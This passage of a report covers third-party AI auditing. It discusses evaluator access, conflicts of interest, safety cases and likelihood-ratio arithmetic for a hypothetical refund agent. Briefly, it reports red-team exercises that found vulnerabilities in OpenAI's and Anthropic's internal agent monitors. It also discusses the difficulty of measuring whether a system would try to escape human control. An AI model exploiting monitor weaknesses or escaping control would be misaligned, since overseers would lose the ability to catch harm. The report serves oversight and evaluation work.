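- Control: whether the agents a developer uses internally could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
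- AI research: how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Outsiders can't answer these questions by testing a public model. They need incident records, details of training and access to the systems that monitor agents.

METR has already tried part of the work on control. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. An earlier three-week exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. These findings show that a monitor can miss things, but not that any agent has exploited the vulnerabilities.

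On 15 October Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some details, such as customer data or aspects of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees.

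Redactions can still leave readers relying on the auditor's word. METR has studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the public version of this work leaves out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore can't judge whether the omitted findings support those conclusions.

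### Time, money and permission to publish

Other evaluators get far less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra before its release. NPR reports that it received four and had to narrow its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard for working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities.

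Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it uses their AI products for free and works with their unreleased models. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. In September Anthropic gave embedded access to evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products. The two firms didn't address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

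Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit promotes independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but independent assurance firms make up a relatively small part of that market. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear power and AI, points out that people with the right expertise have probably worked with the people they will be judging.

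A conflict of interest can weaken a clean report as evidence of adequacy without making the report false. Suppose an auditor would find a serious flaw in 90% of inadequate agents and wrongly report one in 10% of adequate agents. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio for inadequacy of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If pressure from clients leads the auditor to drop half of all unfavourable findings, the ratio rises to 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, even though the report would look exactly the same.

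Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of outside access, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, UA.News reports. If a company commissions only one audit, a published pass still has a ratio of 0.11, even if the company would have withheld a bad result. A published pass is weaker evidence if the company can choose among several audits. An inadequate agent has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits of this kind, and an adequate agent is almost certain to, so a single published pass has a ratio of about 0.41. Readers therefore need to know how many audits the company commissioned, and they should be suspicious if they know about an audit but never see its result.

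### What governments and companies have promised

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. According to Desai, the accord also calls for an independent board committee to oversee the findings, but doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

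California's SB-53 requires reports on catastrophic risk and prompt disclosure of serious incidents, but it dropped SB-1047's requirement for an outside safety determination. According to NPR, the EU AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds growing interest in outside assessment among American states, Congress and industry, but warns that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. A legal duty to hire an auditor wouldn't fix that, though it could give the auditor more time and a stronger negotiating position.

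### A safety case for the refund agent

None of the evidence collected so far settles whether the refund agent is adequate. A safety case is an attempt to combine that evidence. It starts with one claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough. People most often leave out the argument. For example, the payment processor's list supports a claim about March's refunds only if every refund went through that processor.

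Suppose the retailer has switched to version 5 of its rules, which adds up the refunds on each order. The retailer's overall claim is that until 30 June, the agent will handle up to 10,000 requests a month, cost the retailer no more than $2,000 a month on average in wrongful refunds, and wrongly refuse no more than 1% of valid requests. The table divides this claim into the four claims from the beginning of the report.

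| Claim | Evidence | Why it would be enough | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has followed its rules | Every payment matched to an identity check and, where needed, an approval | A refund that broke the rules would appear in the payment processor's list | Store credit, which an older tool issues without using the processor |
| The rules are right | A solver's proof that no order gets more than $200 without approval; scenarios from a fraud investigator; customers' complaints | The proof covers every possible request, and the other two look for requirements that nobody gave the solver | A way to pay customers who fail the identity check because they have changed phone numbers |
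| The agent will behave acceptably | 300 clean simulated requests; five clean red-team campaigns; 500 real requests that staff investigated fully | The requests resemble next month's, and the people and programs checking them catch most failures | About 3,000 clean trials under version 5, since the simulated ones used version 4; the share of failures that the checks miss |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | Estimated losses for the retailer and its customers; the name of the manager who accepts them | The benefits justify the losses, and customers can have mistakes corrected | Any sign that customers would accept a 1% rate of wrongful refusals |

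The third row is the weakest. Even if the 300 simulated requests counted, they would only put the rate of wrongful payments below 1%, which is ten times the rate the retailer can accept. The excellent payment records in the first row can't make up for this, because they support a different claim. The retailer could keep the case but narrow the claim, for instance to refunds under $50.

### Recording objections

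The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system, so someone else should look for reasons each step might be wrong. A useful record gives each objection, the claim it affects and how the objection was handled. The retailer's record might include these four objections.

| Objection | Claim affected | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can issue store credit through the older tool | Followed its rules | Engineers removed the tool and confirmed that the agent could no longer call it | Answered |
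| One simulator produced all the test customers | Will behave acceptably | Staff will test the agent on copies of real requests | Open |
| Employees may approve large refunds without reading them | Remaining risk is tolerable | The retailer will submit fake requests and count the approvals | Open |
| A thief with both the customer's password and phone can pass the identity check | The rules are right | The retailer will reimburse the customer and has included the cost in its estimate | Accepted |

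Reviewers should keep the answered objections on record. If an engineer restores the older tool in May, the first objection reopens, and so does the claim that depended on its answer. The insurer can also use objections marked "accepted" to see which losses the retailer already expects.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to safety cases for frontier models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* worries that people are talking about auditing safety policies and checking safety cases before the science can support it. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that developers rarely make structured claims about loss of control that an outsider could verify or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. So an auditor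 can confirm that a safety case has every required part and still have little idea whether its conclusion is true.

Cotra accepts that outside groups have a valuable role here and wants developers to publish their evidence so that standards can develop. The refund agent is much easier to assess, because the retailer can count wrongful refunds and estimate how many it missed.

### Three results from one simulator

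Suppose the retailer has three results for its third claim: a clean test suite, a clean red-team campaign and a clean set of repeated runs. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. It is tempting to multiply them and get 0.125, which would lower a 50% probability of inadequacy to 11%. The correct formula is

$$\Lambda(r_1,r_2,r_3)=\Lambda(r_1)\times\Lambda(r_2\mid r_1)\times\Lambda(r_3\mid r_1,r_2)$$

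where each later ratio takes the earlier results as known. The three ratios stay at 0.5 only if the results are independent, both among adequate agents and among inadequate ones.

All three results came from one simulator. If none of its customers splits a refund, an agent that pays split refunds will pass all three tests. In the extreme case, a pass on the first test guarantees a pass on the other two. The other two ratios are then 1, so the combined ratio is still the first test's 0.5.

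Most real cases lie in between. Suppose an adequate agent always passes. If the agent is inadequate, there is a 40% chance that the simulator leaves out the situation in which the agent fails, in which case the agent passes all three tests. If the simulator includes that situation, the agent has a one in six chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Each test on its own still has a ratio of 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. But the ratio for all three is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³, or about 0.40, and the probability of inadequacy falls only to 29%. No number of additional tests in the same simulator could bring the ratio below 0.4.

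Results can depend on each other in less obvious ways. The retailer's test suite and red team may use the same language model to judge success, or two vendors' agents may run on the same underlying model. An outside auditor who only reruns the vendor's tests is independent of the vendor, but the new results have the same gaps as the old ones. The retailer would learn more by testing the agent on real requests or by having the fraud investigator write new scenarios.

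A safety case can show this by listing the simulator, the judge and the source of the requests beside each result. If two results share any of these, the retailer should ask how a flaw in it would affect both. The retailer will rarely know the exact ratio, but it can avoid claiming 0.125.

### How much evidence is enough

As in Kaur's example of the unsafe system, the cost of a mistake sets the odds at which deployment makes sense. Let S be what the retailer gains each month by deploying an adequate agent, and H what it loses by deploying an inadequate one. Deployment is worthwhile on average if

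$$\text{odds that the policy is inadequate} < \frac{S}{H}$$

If the wording from the forum spreads again, an inadequate agent with a $200 limit could lose $100,000 a month. If an adequate one saves $10,000 in staff time, the odds of inadequacy have to be below 0.1 for the expected savings to exceed the expected loss. The retailer starts from even odds, so the combined likelihood ratio also has to be below 0.1.

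Collecting evidence lowers the odds, but the retailer can also reduce H by giving the agent less power. The table compares three sets of permissions, assuming that employees who review every refund stop 95% of the wrongful ones.

| Permissions | Monthly loss if inadequate | Monthly saving if adequate | Ratio needed | Enough if the three results are independent (0.125)? | Enough if they share the simulator (0.40)? |
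|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 0.10 | No | No |
| Refunds up to $50 | $25,000 | $6,000 | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| Refunds up to $200, each approved by an employee | $5,000 | $4,000 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

The retailer can justify only the last row with its current results. One more independent result with a ratio of 0.5 would be enough to justify the first row if the first three results were also independent. More runs in the shared simulator would never be enough.

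Gathering better evidence may cost more than it saves. Suppose the retailer already has enough evidence for the $50 limit, but staff would need to investigate 3,000 real requests, at $5 each, to justify raising it to $200. The investigation would cost $15,000 and the higher limit would save another $4,000 a month, so the retailer would recover the cost in just under four months. If it replaces its model every three months, the evidence will be out of date before then, and the retailer should keep the $50 limit.

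Limiting permissions is also the better choice when no realistic amount of testing could settle the claim. Evidence about a one-in-a-million loss could take decades to collect, but an engineer can spend an afternoon blocking the agent from making $1 million payments. Limiting permissions is also better when the concern is a hidden tendency that might not appear in any test. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish evidence about the model from control, which limits the damage whether or not the model is misaligned, as long as the safeguards hold.

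The safeguards need evidence too. A payment limit is relatively easy to verify, because a solver can check the rule and an auditor can compare it with the payment processor's records, but human approval is harder to verify. If the employees stop only half of the wrongful refunds instead of 95%, the possible loss in the last row rises to $50,000 and the ratio needed falls to 0.08, which is stricter than for an agent that pays refunds up to $200 by itself. The retailer should therefore test the employees with its fake requests before relying on them.

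None of the three sets of permissions helps the customers who fail the identity check because they have changed phone numbers. The retailer has to change the check or give them another way to prove who they are.
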